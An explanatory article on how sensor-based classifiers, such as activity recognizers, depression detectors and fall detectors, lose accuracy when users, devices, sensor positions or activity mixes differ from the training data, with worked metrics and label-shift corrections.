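# Evaluating classifiers when users and contexts differ from the training data

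## What is a fused classifier, and what can differ between testing and use?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It learns how to do this from training data, which consists of inputs that someone has already marked with the correct class, or label. Many classifiers use several sources of input at once. For example, a fall alarm may use a motion sensor and a microphone. Each source is called a stream, and combining the streams into one decision is called fusion.

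Before release, developers test the classifier on labelled data held out from training and report how often it was right. People whose bodies, devices and routines differ from those in the training data then use it. Any difference between the training data and the data in use is called distribution shift, and it can make the reported score a poor guide to how accurate the classifier is for users.

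### From movement to a label

A phone in a trouser pocket and a watch on the wrist can together label every five seconds of a person's movement as walking, sitting or climbing stairs, a task called human activity recognition. Each device contains an accelerometer, which measures acceleration along three axes, and a gyroscope, which measures the speed of rotation about three axes, so there are four streams of data. The participants in *Human Activity Recognition using Deep Learning Models* (2021) carried this equipment. In *Complex Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphone and Wrist-Worn Motion Sensors* (2016), Shoaib, Bosch and colleagues used a similar setup, with a second phone at the wrist instead of a watch.

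The signals are continuous, so the designer has to divide them into segments, usually with a sliding window. *Window Size Impact in Human Activity Recognition* (Banos, Galvez and colleagues, 2014) describes this method as splitting the signal into stretches of fixed length with no gaps between them, though some designers let neighbouring windows overlap. Earlier systems used windows from a tenth of a second to more than twelve seconds long. Each window yields one decision, so a shorter window gives a faster decision based on less movement. Some windows will include parts of two activities, such as the last steps along a corridor and the first steps up a flight of stairs.

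Shoaib and colleagues used a rate of 50 readings a second. At that rate, a five-second window holds 250 readings on each of twelve axes, or 3,000 numbers. Few of these matter individually, so the next step reduces them to features, which are quantities that summarize the window. Shoaib and colleagues used two kinds, the mean and the standard deviation. They computed both for each sensor's three axes and for the overall magnitude of its signal, which gives eight features per stream and 32 in the running example.

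Even features this simple carry assumptions about how people use the device. The mean of an accelerometer axis depends largely on the device's orientation relative to gravity, which helps to tell one still posture from another. But a phone turned upside down in the pocket produces different features even when its owner is doing the same thing. Shoaib and colleagues included the magnitude because it does not change when the phone turns. Many newer systems replace the hand-picked features with an embedding, a summary of each window that a neural network learns, while the rest of the chain stays much the same.

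### Early and late fusion

The designer still has to choose where to combine the four streams. *Recognizing Detailed Human Context In-the-Wild from Smartphones and Smartwatches* (Vaizman, Ellis and Lanckriet, 2016) describes the main options for a phone-and-watch system that treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question, such as "is this person climbing stairs?"

Early fusion combines the streams before any classification. The system first puts the features on a common scale by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed from the training data. It then joins the features of all streams into one list (32 numbers in the running example) and trains a single classifier on it. Vaizman and colleagues used logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.

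In late fusion, each stream has its own classifier, and a rule combines their scores. Suppose the classifiers for the phone's two sensors give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 for stairs, and those for the watch's two sensors give 0.4 and 0.5. The simplest rule averages the four probabilities to get 0.65 and answers yes because that is above 0.5. This gives every stream equal weight, in the hope that an uninformative stream will produce a score near 0.5 and so move the average little. A second version of the rule learns the weights from the training data, using another logistic regression that takes the four probabilities as inputs. For stairs, the phone in the pocket would presumably get more weight than the watch.

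The choice depends partly on what data there is. Early fusion needs plenty of training windows in which every stream is present. Late fusion can train each classifier on whatever windows contain its own stream, which is handy when people take their watches off. But late fusion throws something away. Mohamady, Burchard and Van Laerhoven (2026), in *A Comparison of Fusion Techniques for Multi-Modal Human Activity Recognition*, give the example of humid air together with repetitive arm movement: the pair may point to an activity more clearly than either signal does alone, and a system that combines only finished scores cannot discover this. (Early fusion with plain logistic regression makes little of such pairs either, since it only adds up weighted features. A decision tree or a neural network can do more with them.)

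Authors define early and late fusion differently. Mohamady and colleagues reserve "early fusion" for joining raw or barely processed readings, and call the joining of embeddings "late embedding fusion". A simpler rule is to call fusion late if each stream gets its own score before the streams are combined, and early otherwise.

### How the data can change

The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of each pairing of a window's features, X, with its correct label, Y, that is, how often a given pattern of movement occurs with a given activity. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Napoli and Borin, 2026) defines a domain by such a distribution, along with the sets of possible inputs and labels. The data from one wearer, one model of watch or one research site form a domain. Napoli and Borin add that converting the readings to another unit does not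 create a new domain in any meaningful sense, because the process that generates the data stays the same. A new user, device, sensor position or recording protocol does change that process. *Towards Generalizable Human Activity Recognition* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2025) likewise expresses a change of person, device or position as a change in the joint distribution.

Probability theory offers two ways of taking this distribution apart:

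P(X,Y) = P(Y) × P(X|Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

The first multiplies how common each activity is, P(Y), by how likely each pattern of movement is during that activity, P(X|Y). The second multiplies how common each pattern of movement is, P(X), by how likely each activity is given that pattern, P(Y|X). Suppose that stairs take up 10% of all windows, and that a strong vertical jolt appears in 60% of stair windows and in 10% of the others. The first calculation gives 0.10 × 0.60, so 6% of all windows are stair windows with a jolt. For the second, 15% of all windows contain a jolt (6% from stairs and 9% from everything else), and 40% of those are stair windows, so 0.15 × 0.40 again gives 6%.

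González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, classify shifts by which of these parts change and which hold still.

Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. The owner of the phone and watch moves from a ground-floor flat to a fifth-floor one without a lift. She now climbs more stairs, but each climb produces the same kind of signal as before. If stairs go from 10% to 20% of her windows, the share of jolting windows that are stairs rises from 40% to 60%. So P(Y|X) has changed too, and the probabilities that a classifier learned under the old mix are now wrong. González and colleagues use the older name, prior probability shift, and list half a dozen others.

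Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose the training data came mostly from slow walkers, but the users walk briskly. Brisk patterns become more common, but they still mean walking as long as no other activity produces the same patterns. The classifier may still fail because it had few windows of brisk walking to learn from.

With concept shift, P(Y|X) itself changes because a different label is now correct for the same input. For example, the people who labelled the training data might count the few level steps on a landing as part of climbing stairs, while a later health study counts them as walking. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) links this kind of shift to classes that people define relative to some frame of reference, and many everyday activities are classes of this kind. Vaizman and colleagues deliberately did not tell their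 participants what "walking" meant, so two of them could label the same behaviour differently. Collecting more sensor data will not fix this without new labels.

Real changes seldom involve only one of these kinds. A new wearer may live on a higher floor, walk faster and define stairs differently. The same physical change can also count as different kinds of shift, depending on its details. If a heavy-footed user's ordinary walking produces the jolts that other people produce on stairs, the likely label for a jolting window differs from what it was in training, so P(Y|X) has changed even though the definition of walking has not. *Domain Generalization in Machine Learning Models for Wireless Communications* (2023) lists a change in P(X|Y), the signals that a class produces, as a fourth kind, called conditional shift. Not carrying the phone can have a similar effect. Some of Vaizman's participants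 ran on a treadmill with the phone motionless beside them, and a classifier trained only on phones in pockets would label them as at rest.

*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) studies mixed shifts in which the new probability of each pairing of input and label equals the old one multiplied by a factor for the input and a factor for the label. It shows that any such change amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. That would cover a user who climbs more and walks faster. It does not cover the heavy-footed walker, because jolts become more common in her walking but stay just as common in her climbing, and a single factor for jolts cannot express both.

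Recordings without labels can't always show which kind of shift has occurred. Suppose jolts now appear in 20% of a user's windows, up from 15%. Under label shift, stairs have doubled to 20% of her windows. Under covariate shift, 40% of jolting windows are still stairs, and stairs make up only about 12% of all her windows. The recordings fit both explanations equally well, so the evaluator has to know something about the user to choose between them. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) makes the general point that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot separate the two kinds of shift.

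### Measuring accuracy

Whether a shift is harmful depends on which errors matter. A confusion table compares the true activities with the labels the classifier gave. The one below uses invented figures for 1,000 windows.

| True activity | Labelled walking | Labelled sitting | Labelled stairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 250 | 10 | 40 | 300 |
| Sitting | 10 | 585 | 5 | 600 |
| Stairs | 18 | 2 | 80 | 100 |
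| Total | 278 | 597 | 125 | 1,000 |

Overall accuracy is the share of all windows that the classifier labels correctly. Here that is 250 + 585 + 80 = 915 out of 1,000, or 91.5%. The other measures are calculated for one class at a time, and this example uses stairs as the class to detect.

- Sensitivity (or recall) is the share of true stair windows that the classifier detected: 80 of 100, or 80%. The miss rate is the remaining 20%.
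- The false positive rate is the share of other windows that it wrongly labelled as stairs: 45 of 900, or 5%. Specificity is one minus this, 95%.
- Precision is the share of windows labelled as stairs that really were stairs: 80 of 125, or 64%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which is twice their product divided by their sum: 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / 1.44, or about 0.71.
- Balanced accuracy is the plain average of sensitivity and specificity: (80% + 95%) / 2, or 87.5%.

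When a classifier has several classes, researchers often compute F1 for each class and average the results into a "macro" F1. Here the F1 is 0.87 for walking and 0.98 for sitting, and the macro F1 is 0.85. Every class counts equally in that average, however rare it is.

A useless classifier can have high accuracy. A program that always answers "no stairs" is right for 900 of these 1,000 windows, compared with 935 for the real classifier. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss. Vaizman and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy for this reason, and they distrust precision and F1 because both depend heavily on how rare a label is. However, the owner of the watch may most want to know its precision, which is how often it is right when it reports stairs. Precision falls as stairs become rarer, even if the classifier's accuracy on windows with stairs and its accuracy on windows without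 them both stay the same.

### What a test score estimates

All of these figures depend on the test data as well as the classifier. The 91.5% is an average over one set of windows, 60% of which were of sitting, from particular people who carried their devices in a particular way.

Shoaib and colleagues collected their data under narrow conditions. Ten healthy men aged 23 to 35 kept the phone upright in the right pocket with its screen towards the body, and they climbed the stairs of one five-floor university building. The researchers used 30 minutes of data for each of thirteen activities, two of which were walking upstairs and walking downstairs, so stairs account for about 15% of the data. This design is sensible for comparing sensors, which was its purpose, but it does not resemble many people's day. Vaizman and colleagues let 60 people use their own phones however they liked for about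 a week, which is much closer to ordinary use, but nearly all the participants were students or research assistants and the oldest was 42.

A test score can differ from performance in use for two reasons. First, a test covers a limited number of people and windows, so another sample from the same source would have given a somewhat different score. More data of the same kind reduces this error. Second, the source itself may differ from the intended use, and a thousand more hours of data from the same ten men would not reduce that difference.

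Evaluators of language models also have to choose what to estimate. According to ExecutiveGov, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is an estimate for a broader population of similar questions. For the phone and watch, the broader population might be new days for the same wearers, new wearers of the same age, or anybody who buys the watch. How the tester divides the data between training and test determines which of these populations the score can estimate performance for. A figure such as "80% of stair windows detected" has no clear meaning until the tester names the people, the devices and the mix of activities.

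## How much accuracy is lost with new people, devices and sensor positions?

Published estimates of the loss differ widely. The survey by Cai and colleagues cites a 42.4% fall in activity recognition accuracy when the domain changes in several ways. *Learning About Social Context from Smartphone Data* (2023) reports a difference of about 3% for some phone-based classifiers trained in four countries and used in a fifth. The estimates vary partly because different things changed between training and test, and partly because researchers compared the new score with different baselines.

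### Why the same activity gives different readings

An accelerometer also measures gravity, so even a modest tilt changes its readings. When a phone stands upright in a pocket, nearly all of gravity's 9.8 metres per second squared is measured along the long axis. If the phone tilts by 30 degrees, the long axis reads 8.5 and another axis reads 4.9. Looser trousers can cause this much tilt. The tilt also affects the gyroscope, which then records part of the thigh's swing on a different axis.

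People also walk differently from one another. A six-second window holds ten steps at 100 steps a minute and twelve at 120. Some people shuffle or lean on a stick.

Moving the sensor to another part of the body changes the signal it records for the same activity. The shock of a footfall is much stronger at the ankle than at the chest. A wrist swings during walking, unless the hand is in a pocket or carrying a bag. The thigh is roughly level when a person sits and upright when they stand, while the chest is upright in both cases. A classifier trained on chest data therefore has little chance to learn how sitting appears in thigh data.

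Cai and colleagues note that devices also differ in sampling rate, sensitivity and noise. If a program puts 250 readings in each window, a phone that takes 100 readings a second instead of 50 fills each window in half the time, so the window contains half as many of a walker's steps.

Data streams such as location, screen use and sleep vary mainly with daily routine. A nurse on night shifts sleeps at noon and travels at midnight, and a classifier trained on data from office workers may wrongly classify this pattern as a sign of illness.

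### Activity recognition on unfamiliar datasets

Cai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *BenchHAR*, tested activity recognition on an unusually varied collection of 14 public datasets from 11 countries, covering over 300 people and 13 body positions. The collection includes the recordings of ten men by Shoaib and colleagues. The researchers cut the accelerometer and gyroscope signals into about 258,000 six-second windows, or 430 hours. The datasets cover 62 activities, but most activities appear in very few datasets, so the tests use the eight most widely shared: sitting, standing, lying, walking, running, jumping, going up stairs and going down stairs.

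The researchers converted every recording to 20 readings a second and rescaled each window. This removes simple differences in sampling rate and signal strength, so the losses they report are what remained after those corrections. (The usual form of such rescaling subtracts the mean of each axis, and with it the gravity reading that helps to tell lying from standing. If they used that form, some scores may be low even without any shift.)

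All the systems compared learn in two stages. First, an encoder learns to turn each window of sensor data into an embedding, using unlabelled recordings, for example by filling in blanked-out stretches. Then a classifier learns from labelled windows which embeddings go with which activity. Eight training methods, three encoder designs, four classifier designs and two choices of sensors (the accelerometer alone, or with the gyroscope) make 192 combinations.

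For the main test, the researchers divided the datasets into five groups of two or three and left one group out of the training data at a time. In one round, they trained the systems on eleven datasets and tested them on labelling movements from the other three, which covered 90 people in Bangladesh, 30 in Italy and 10 in the Netherlands.

The best combination reached an average F1 of 61.31% over the five rounds. Guessing among eight equally common activities would be right 12.5% of the time, so the system had learned a good deal that carried over. Cai, Feng and colleagues say that studies that train and test within one dataset achieve over 80%, but they give no reference for that figure and report no such test of their own systems. The gap of about 20 points is therefore only a rough guide to the loss.

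The 61.31% is also the highest of 192 results. A developer who had to choose a system before seeing these scores would probably have done worse. The strongest training method averaged 57% across all the designs, and the weakest averaged 35%. The best combination's scores also varied with the test data, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points across the five groups of datasets.

### New people, devices and positions tested separately

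In further tests, Cai, Feng and colleagues regrouped the same windows by person, type of device or part of the body. They used four of the eight training methods, each with the encoder and classifier that had worked best for it. The figures below are averages over these four.

| What was new in the test | F1, accelerometer only | F1, accelerometer and gyroscope |
|---|---|---|
| People | 70.3% | 73.1% |
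| Device: trained on consumer, tested on research devices | 55.9% | 56.3% |
| Device: trained on research, tested on consumer devices | 50.8% | 48.3% |
| Position: trunk to upper limb | 49.5% | 52.5% |
| Position: trunk to lower limb | 38.3% | 43.0% |
| Position: upper limb to trunk | 49.6% | 47.7% |
| Position: upper limb to lower limb | 42.6% | 42.5% |
| Position: lower limb to trunk | 44.4% | 47.8% |
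| Position: lower limb to upper limb | 44.0% | 47.7% |

These figures are averages of four methods, so it is fairer to compare them with the best score each of those methods achieved on unfamiliar datasets (between 59% and 61%) than with the single best result of 61.31%. On that basis, F1 was roughly 10 to 13 points higher for new people from familiar datasets than for people from unfamiliar ones. This makes sense because when the researchers held back a person, the training data still included other people from the same study, who had the same device in the same position and the same instructions. Cai, Feng and colleagues warn that this kind of test may overstate how well a system will do in real use.

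The collection has no score for people who were already in the training data, so the 70 to 73% doesn't measure how much accuracy drops for new people. Some of the errors would occur even with familiar people, because standing and sitting are hard to tell apart at many sensor positions.

In the device test, the people, countries and recording protocols change along with the device type, and often the sensor's position on the body does too, because each dataset contains either consumer devices (phones and smartwatches) or research sensors, never both. Cai, Feng and colleagues conclude that data from consumer devices transfers better. But the nine consumer datasets include about 250 people, and the five research datasets only about 90. Having more people to learn from might explain the advantage just as well.

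The position scores are the lowest in the table, and most are well below the scores for unfamiliar datasets, probably because the training data in the position test is less varied. A system trained on ten or more datasets usually has training data from the wrist, the waist and the leg, even if the test dataset is new. In the position test, a system trained only on the trunk has no leg data. It also has less data overall, since two of the three body regions are missing.

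The worst result, 38.3%, comes from training on the trunk and testing on the legs, which fits what happens to the thigh when a person sits down. Cai, Feng and colleagues conclude more broadly that data from the limbs carries over to the trunk better than the reverse. Their figures support this for the legs but not for the arms, where the two directions are equal with the accelerometer alone and the systems trained on the trunk do better by almost five points with both sensors.

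The researchers used unfamiliar datasets to test whether more data of the same kind could close these gaps. Raising the share of labelled data from 1% to 10% helped a lot, but adding more after that did not. More unlabelled recordings of the eight activities kept improving the scores, while unlabelled recordings of other activities made no difference.

### Depression detection when the population changes

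Depression is harder to detect from sensor data than walking is, because the data record habits that are only loosely connected with depression. *GLOBEM Dataset* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes data from 497 students at one American university, collected over ten weeks each spring from 2018 to 2021. Some students took part in more than one year. A phone app logged their location, screen use, calls and nearby Bluetooth devices, and a Fitbit wristband logged their steps and sleep.

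The labels came from screening questionnaires, which do not diagnose depression. A report counted as positive if its score indicated at least mild depressive symptoms, which was true of about 40% of the end-of-term reports and 47% of the weekly ones.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt nine published depression detectors and added nine methods that aim to learn patterns common to several domains. Each algorithm used the preceding four weeks of data to decide whether a student had symptoms. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, on which guessing gets 50%. For a baseline, they trained each algorithm on the first 80% of every student's data in a given year and tested it on the remaining 20%. They then ran three harder tests.

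The first of the three methods was to leave one dataset out, training on three of the years and testing on the fourth. This measures the combined effect of a largely new set of students and whatever else was different that year. It is the closest of the three to an ordinary release, in which a developer trains on past studies and next year's users get the product.

Another test split the data at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers trained the algorithms on data from 2018 and 2019 and tested them on data from 2020 and 2021, then swapped the two periods. The university stayed the same, but routines changed sharply. Students took nearly half as many steps a day, visited fewer places and spent more time on their phones. By 2021 they travelled almost as far as students had before the pandemic, but their step counts were still low. Most of the students in the two periods were also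 different people, so the test does not fully isolate the effect of routine.

The last test used only students who took part in several years. Each algorithm was trained on these students' data from one year and tested on their data from another. This removes differences between people but leaves changes over time, such as new courses, new housing and, for some students, the pandemic.

The table gives balanced accuracies for three of the 18 algorithms. The first builds its features from association rules, which are combinations of behaviours that often occur together. The second uses late fusion, which means training one model per stream and combining their outputs. The third, Reorder, is a neural network trained to detect depression and, at the same time, to put shuffled sequences of behaviour back in order.

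| Test | Association rules | One model per stream | Reorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later weeks, same students and year | 69.1% | 64.9% | 62.6% |
| One year held out | 50.2% | 53.6% | 54.7% |
| Before and after COVID | 51.9% | 52.8% | 52.5% |
| Same students, different years | 49.4% | 54.5% | 57.3% |

The highest figure in each row is the best result that any of the 18 algorithms achieved on that test. The algorithm that did best on the within-year test, at 69.1%, did no better than guessing when its training data left out a whole year.

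Even the best result for a held-out year would be of little practical use. If 47 of 100 weekly reports have symptoms, and the classifier is right 54.7% of the time both for reports with symptoms and for those without, it detects about 26 of the 47 and wrongly flags about 24 of the other 53. So 52% of the flagged reports have symptoms, compared with 47% of reports picked at random.

The best score fell only slightly further across the start of COVID, from 54.7% for a held-out year to 52.8%, although daily life had changed so much. This difference does not measure how much the change of routine mattered, because a score already close to 50% has almost no room to fall and the COVID test also had one year less of training data.

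One reason for such low scores is that even the best features were only weakly related to depression. The features most closely related to it in all four years were how long students had slept over the past two weeks and how often they unlocked their phones at night. Their correlations with the depression label were only a little over 0.1. A classifier trained on features this weak tends to fit peculiarities of its training group.

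### How much of the loss comes from individual differences?

A companion paper, *GLOBEM* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), examined what makes new data hard for classifiers. The researchers used recordings from 534 students at two American universities in 2018 and 2019, so they could change the university, change the year, or keep both the university and the students the same.

Xu, Liu and colleagues mainly measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen true case higher than a randomly chosen non-case. Random guessing gets 50%. The best algorithm reached 53.1% when tested on data from the other university, 54.2% on data from the other year, and 61.6% on data from the same students in the other year. They conclude that differences between individuals, whether or not they attend the same university, are probably the largest obstacle.

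With ten data points per student to learn from, a simple classifier could identify which of the 534 students a new data point belonged to 87% of the time. It was still right 50% of the time after the researchers rescaled the features to make people more alike. Each student's habits therefore form something close to a separate domain, so an algorithm has to handle a new domain with each new user.

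This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it has gaps. Only 81 students took part in both years, so the 61.6% comes from a small group. If some students report symptoms year after year, an algorithm can also score well on returning students by recognizing who they are, without detecting anything about their current state. The advantage was much smaller in the four-year data of Xu, Zhang and colleagues, where Reorder scored 57.3% on returning students, with a reported spread of three points, and 54.7% on a held-out year. The association-rule algorithm fell from 69.1% to 49.4% even with the same students, so time alone was enough to cause the drop.

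Other studies of depression suggest that the usefulness of sensor data varies from person to person. In the one-year study *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data*, sensor data improved on a simple personal baseline for only some participants. The researchers expect that no single set of sensor signals will suit everyone.

Differences between groups can also inflate a classifier's measured accuracy. *Using wearable data to detect depression severity across clinical and non-clinical samples* combined psychiatric outpatients with students, and its models relied heavily on differences between the two samples. A model can score well on such data partly by identifying which group a person belongs to, which doesn't help in a clinic where everyone is a patient.

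Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest collecting a few weeks of labelled data from each new user and adjusting the model before relying on it. That might be practical for someone willing to fill in questionnaires, but it gives up much of the convenience of passive sensing. In *TimeSRL* (2026), a language model first describes the sensor record in words, then predicts from that description alone. The hope is that a phrase such as "sleeping less than usual" will mean the same thing for different people and devices even when the raw numbers do not.

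Few developers would learn of these losses from their own tests. The review *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* cites a finding that only 2% of passive-sensing studies include external validation, meaning a test on data from outside the original study. The review gives a median of about 60 participants per study. In one case where researchers did check, described in *OAK-Mind* (2026), Müller and colleagues found that GPS data predicted depression much less well in a large, mixed sample than in a small sample of students.

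### Later results, other countries and smaller losses

*EmoPhone* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides data for testing classifiers as these changes build up in steps. The researchers recruited 282 students at a Korean university in 2020, 2021 and 2022. The students carried their own Android phones, wore a Fitbit and answered short questions about their mood many times a day. The classifiers predicted whether each of four ratings was high or low: how pleasant the student felt, how aroused, how stressed, and how disturbed in the current task.

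The average AUC was 59.8% on the students' own later data, 56.8% on new students from the same year, and 54.2% on a different year's study. Each average uses the best model for each rating. The order is the same as in the American data, but each drop is only about three points. AUC for stress fell the most, from 62.7% to 55.4% and then 52.5%. AUC for disturbance hardly changed, at 55.5%, 55.8% and 53.7%.

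The disturbance classifier was barely better than guessing on familiar students, so its accuracy could not fall much further. Its small drop is therefore not evidence that it is robust, because a drop can only be interpreted alongside the starting score.

Zhang and colleagues do not attribute the last step to the passing of time, because the participants, the phones, the available sensor data and the number of daily prompts all changed from one year to the next. They also tried methods designed for transfer to new domains, but none did consistently better than ordinary decision-tree models.

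Classifiers can also lose accuracy in a new country. *Learning About Social Context from Smartphone Data* trained classifiers on phone data from four countries to recognize a person's social situation, then tested them in a fifth, which imitates a company entering a new market. The AUC was always lower than that of a classifier trained in the country itself, but the differences were minor, at about 3% in Denmark and the United Kingdom. Being geographically close did not guarantee a good result, since models from those two countries did not do especially well elsewhere in Europe.

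*Complex Daily Activities, Country-Level Diversity, and Smartphone Sensing* (2023) compares Denmark, Italy, Mongolia, Paraguay and the United Kingdom. Although the researchers used the same protocol in all five countries, models trained in one country did worse in distant ones. Training on four countries and testing on the fifth did not solve the problem, and results in Italy and Mongolia were poor. Some of this may be due to the study design, because the researchers balanced the countries by discarding much of the data from several of them, which left less for training.

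Cross-country tests can also miss the places where the data is worst. *Evaluating Federated Learning for Cross-Country Mood Inference from Smartphone Sensing Data* (2026) drew on a dataset of almost 330,000 mood reports from 782 students in eight countries. It used only six of the countries because the sensor streams from the other two were missing or corrupted. A product released in those two countries would have to work with whatever data the phones there provide.

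## What happens when the mix of activities changes?

A classifier's overall accuracy can fall even if it recognizes each activity as well as it did in testing. This happens when a user spends more of the day on activities that the classifier often gets wrong. It is a case of label shift. Unlike most of the losses in the previous section, this one can be calculated in advance from an ordinary test.

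### One classifier, two users

Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the sensitivities for the separate activities:

accuracy = sum over all activities of (share of windows × sensitivity)

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95% of walking windows, 98% of sitting windows and 60% of stair windows. The table gives its overall accuracy in a test with equal amounts of each activity, for an office worker, and for a courier who delivers to buildings without lifts.

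| Mix | Walking | Sitting | Stairs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal test | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 84.3% |
| Office worker | 15% | 83% | 2% | 96.8% |
| Courier | 40% | 10% | 50% | 77.8% |

The office worker's accuracy is 0.15 × 95% + 0.83 × 98% + 0.02 × 60% = 96.8%. The same classifier is 19 points less accurate for the courier because stairs make up half of the courier's day. The office worker's high accuracy is also very little evidence that the classifier recognizes stairs, since her accuracy would still be 95.6% if it missed every stair window.

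Many laboratory datasets, including the one by Shoaib and colleagues, are close to the equal mix. The overall accuracy measured on such a dataset is right for hardly anybody, but if the developer publishes the sensitivity for each activity, users can calculate the accuracy for their own day. The same calculation works for age groups or sensor positions. Precise estimates of sensitivity matter most for the activities that take up the largest share of a user's day. A ten-point error in the sensitivity for stairs changes the courier's accuracy by five points and the office worker's by only 0.2.

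### Precision when the event is rare

Precision depends even more heavily on the mix. Let s be the sensitivity of a fall detector, f its false positive rate and b the base rate, the share of windows that contain a fall. The detector correctly flags a share s × b of all windows and wrongly flags a share f × (1 − b), so

precision = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

In a laboratory test with 1,000 falls and 1,000 other movements, a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate would flag 900 falls and 10 other movements, for a precision of 98.9%. If only one window in a thousand contained a fall, the same detector would flag 90 of the 100 falls in 100,000 windows, along with 999 of the 99,900 other windows. Its precision would be 90 out of 1,089, or about 8.3%, so about eleven in twelve alarms would be false.

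Better sensitivity would hardly improve precision. A detector that caught every fall, with the same false positive rate, would have a precision of 9.1%. For half of its alarms to be real, the original detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.09%, less than a tenth of its current rate. The same arithmetic applies to any rare class, including harmful requests to a language model.

### Correcting the probabilities

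Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, describe how to correct a classifier's probabilities for a new mix without retraining. The developer multiplies the probability of each class by the ratio of its new share to its old share, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

new P(Y|X) = old P(Y|X) × (new share of Y / old share of Y) / (sum of the same product over all classes)

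This works because P(Y|X) is proportional to P(X|Y) × P(Y). If P(X|Y) has not changed, the correction only has to replace the old P(Y) with the new one. In the earlier example, a jolting window had a 40% chance of being stairs when stairs made up 10% of all windows. If stairs double to 20%, the correction gives 0.4 × 2 = 0.80 for stairs and 0.6 × (0.8 / 0.9) = 0.53 for everything else. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives a 60% probability of stairs, the same answer as before.

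The correction can be large for rare events. If a detector trained on equal numbers of falls and non-falls gives a window a 99% probability of being a fall, the corrected probability is only 9% when one window in a thousand contains a fall.

Developers often create this mismatch on purpose to give a rare class more influence on training. In *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning*, Palmerini, Klenk and colleagues (2020) discarded 90% of the non-fall windows from their training data. A classifier calibrated to the remaining data would overstate the odds of a fall tenfold.

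With two classes, the correction has the same effect as moving the threshold, the score above which the system raises an alarm. It never changes which of two windows the detector rates as more like a fall, so it can set a better balance between missed falls and false alarms, but it can't make the detector better at distinguishing falls from other activities.

### Estimating the new mix without labels

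The correction requires the new mix, and a developer seldom has labels from new users. However, the classifier's own predictions contain information about it. The stair detector in the first section's confusion table had a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. If a share b of a new user's windows are stairs, it should flag 0.80 × b + 0.05 × (1 − b) of them. Suppose it flags 35%. Solving for b gives

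b = (0.35 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.40

So stairs make up 40% of this user's windows, although the detector flagged only 35%.

With more classes, there is one such equation for each label the classifier can give. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) gives the general form. Let C be the confusion matrix, in which each column lists the shares of one true activity's windows that receive each label, so each column adds up to one. Let p be the list of true shares among the new windows and q the list of predicted shares. Then q = C × p, and inverting the matrix gives p = C⁻¹ × q. The method works with any classifier because it uses only the predicted labels.

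Saerens and colleagues instead estimate the mix iteratively. They start from the training mix and use the average of the predicted probabilities as a new estimate. They then correct every probability for that estimate, average again, and repeat until the estimate stops changing. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out that this relies on reasonably accurate initial probabilities, a condition that later papers rarely mention.

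Both methods, and the correction, assume that P(X|Y) is the same in training and in use. For example, a courier's climb has to produce the same range of signals as the climbs in the test data. If couriers climb with parcels in their arms and the detector catches only half of their stair windows, the 80% in the equation is wrong, which makes the estimate wrong too.

Inversion can be unstable even when the assumption holds. The calculation above divides by the difference between the sensitivity and the false positive rate, which is 0.75. For a poor detector with a sensitivity of 30% and a false positive rate of 20%, the difference is 0.10, so an error of one percentage point in the share of flagged windows becomes an error of ten points in the estimate. If the two rates are equal, no solution exists. The same problem arises with several classes when a classifier treats two of them almost alike.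 If sitting and standing windows receive each label in the same proportions, the classifier's output can be used to estimate their combined share but not the share of each. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) discusses an error bound that grows as the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix shrinks. With two classes, the smaller eigenvalue of C is the sensitivity minus the false positive rate.

When events are rare, a small error in a detector's assumed false positive rate can greatly distort the estimate of how often they occur. For example, the fall detector has 90% sensitivity and an assumed false positive rate of 1%, and might be used where 0.1% of windows contain falls. If its true false positive rate is 1.1%, the estimated share of falls is 0.21%, twice the true share. If the true rate is 0.9%, the estimate is below zero. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) therefore replaces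 the single estimate with a region of plausible ones, which accounts for the limited number of windows used to calculate each rate. The region does not account for changes in what the falls themselves look like.

### Simulated falls and real falls

The assumption can fail badly in fall detection. Real falls are rare, and *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (Bagalà, Becker and colleagues, 2012) estimates that recording 100 of them would take about 100,000 days of monitoring. Most developers have instead asked healthy young volunteers to fall onto mats. A volunteer expects the fall and knows the floor is soft, whereas a person who trips grabs at furniture or takes a quick step to recover.

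Bagalà and colleagues tested thirteen published fall-detection algorithms on 29 real falls, in what they believed was the first systematic comparison of this kind. Each wearer had an accelerometer on the lower back. The paper reports 15 wearers but itemizes only ten. Nearly all the falls came from patients with progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare disease related to Parkinson's that causes frequent falls.

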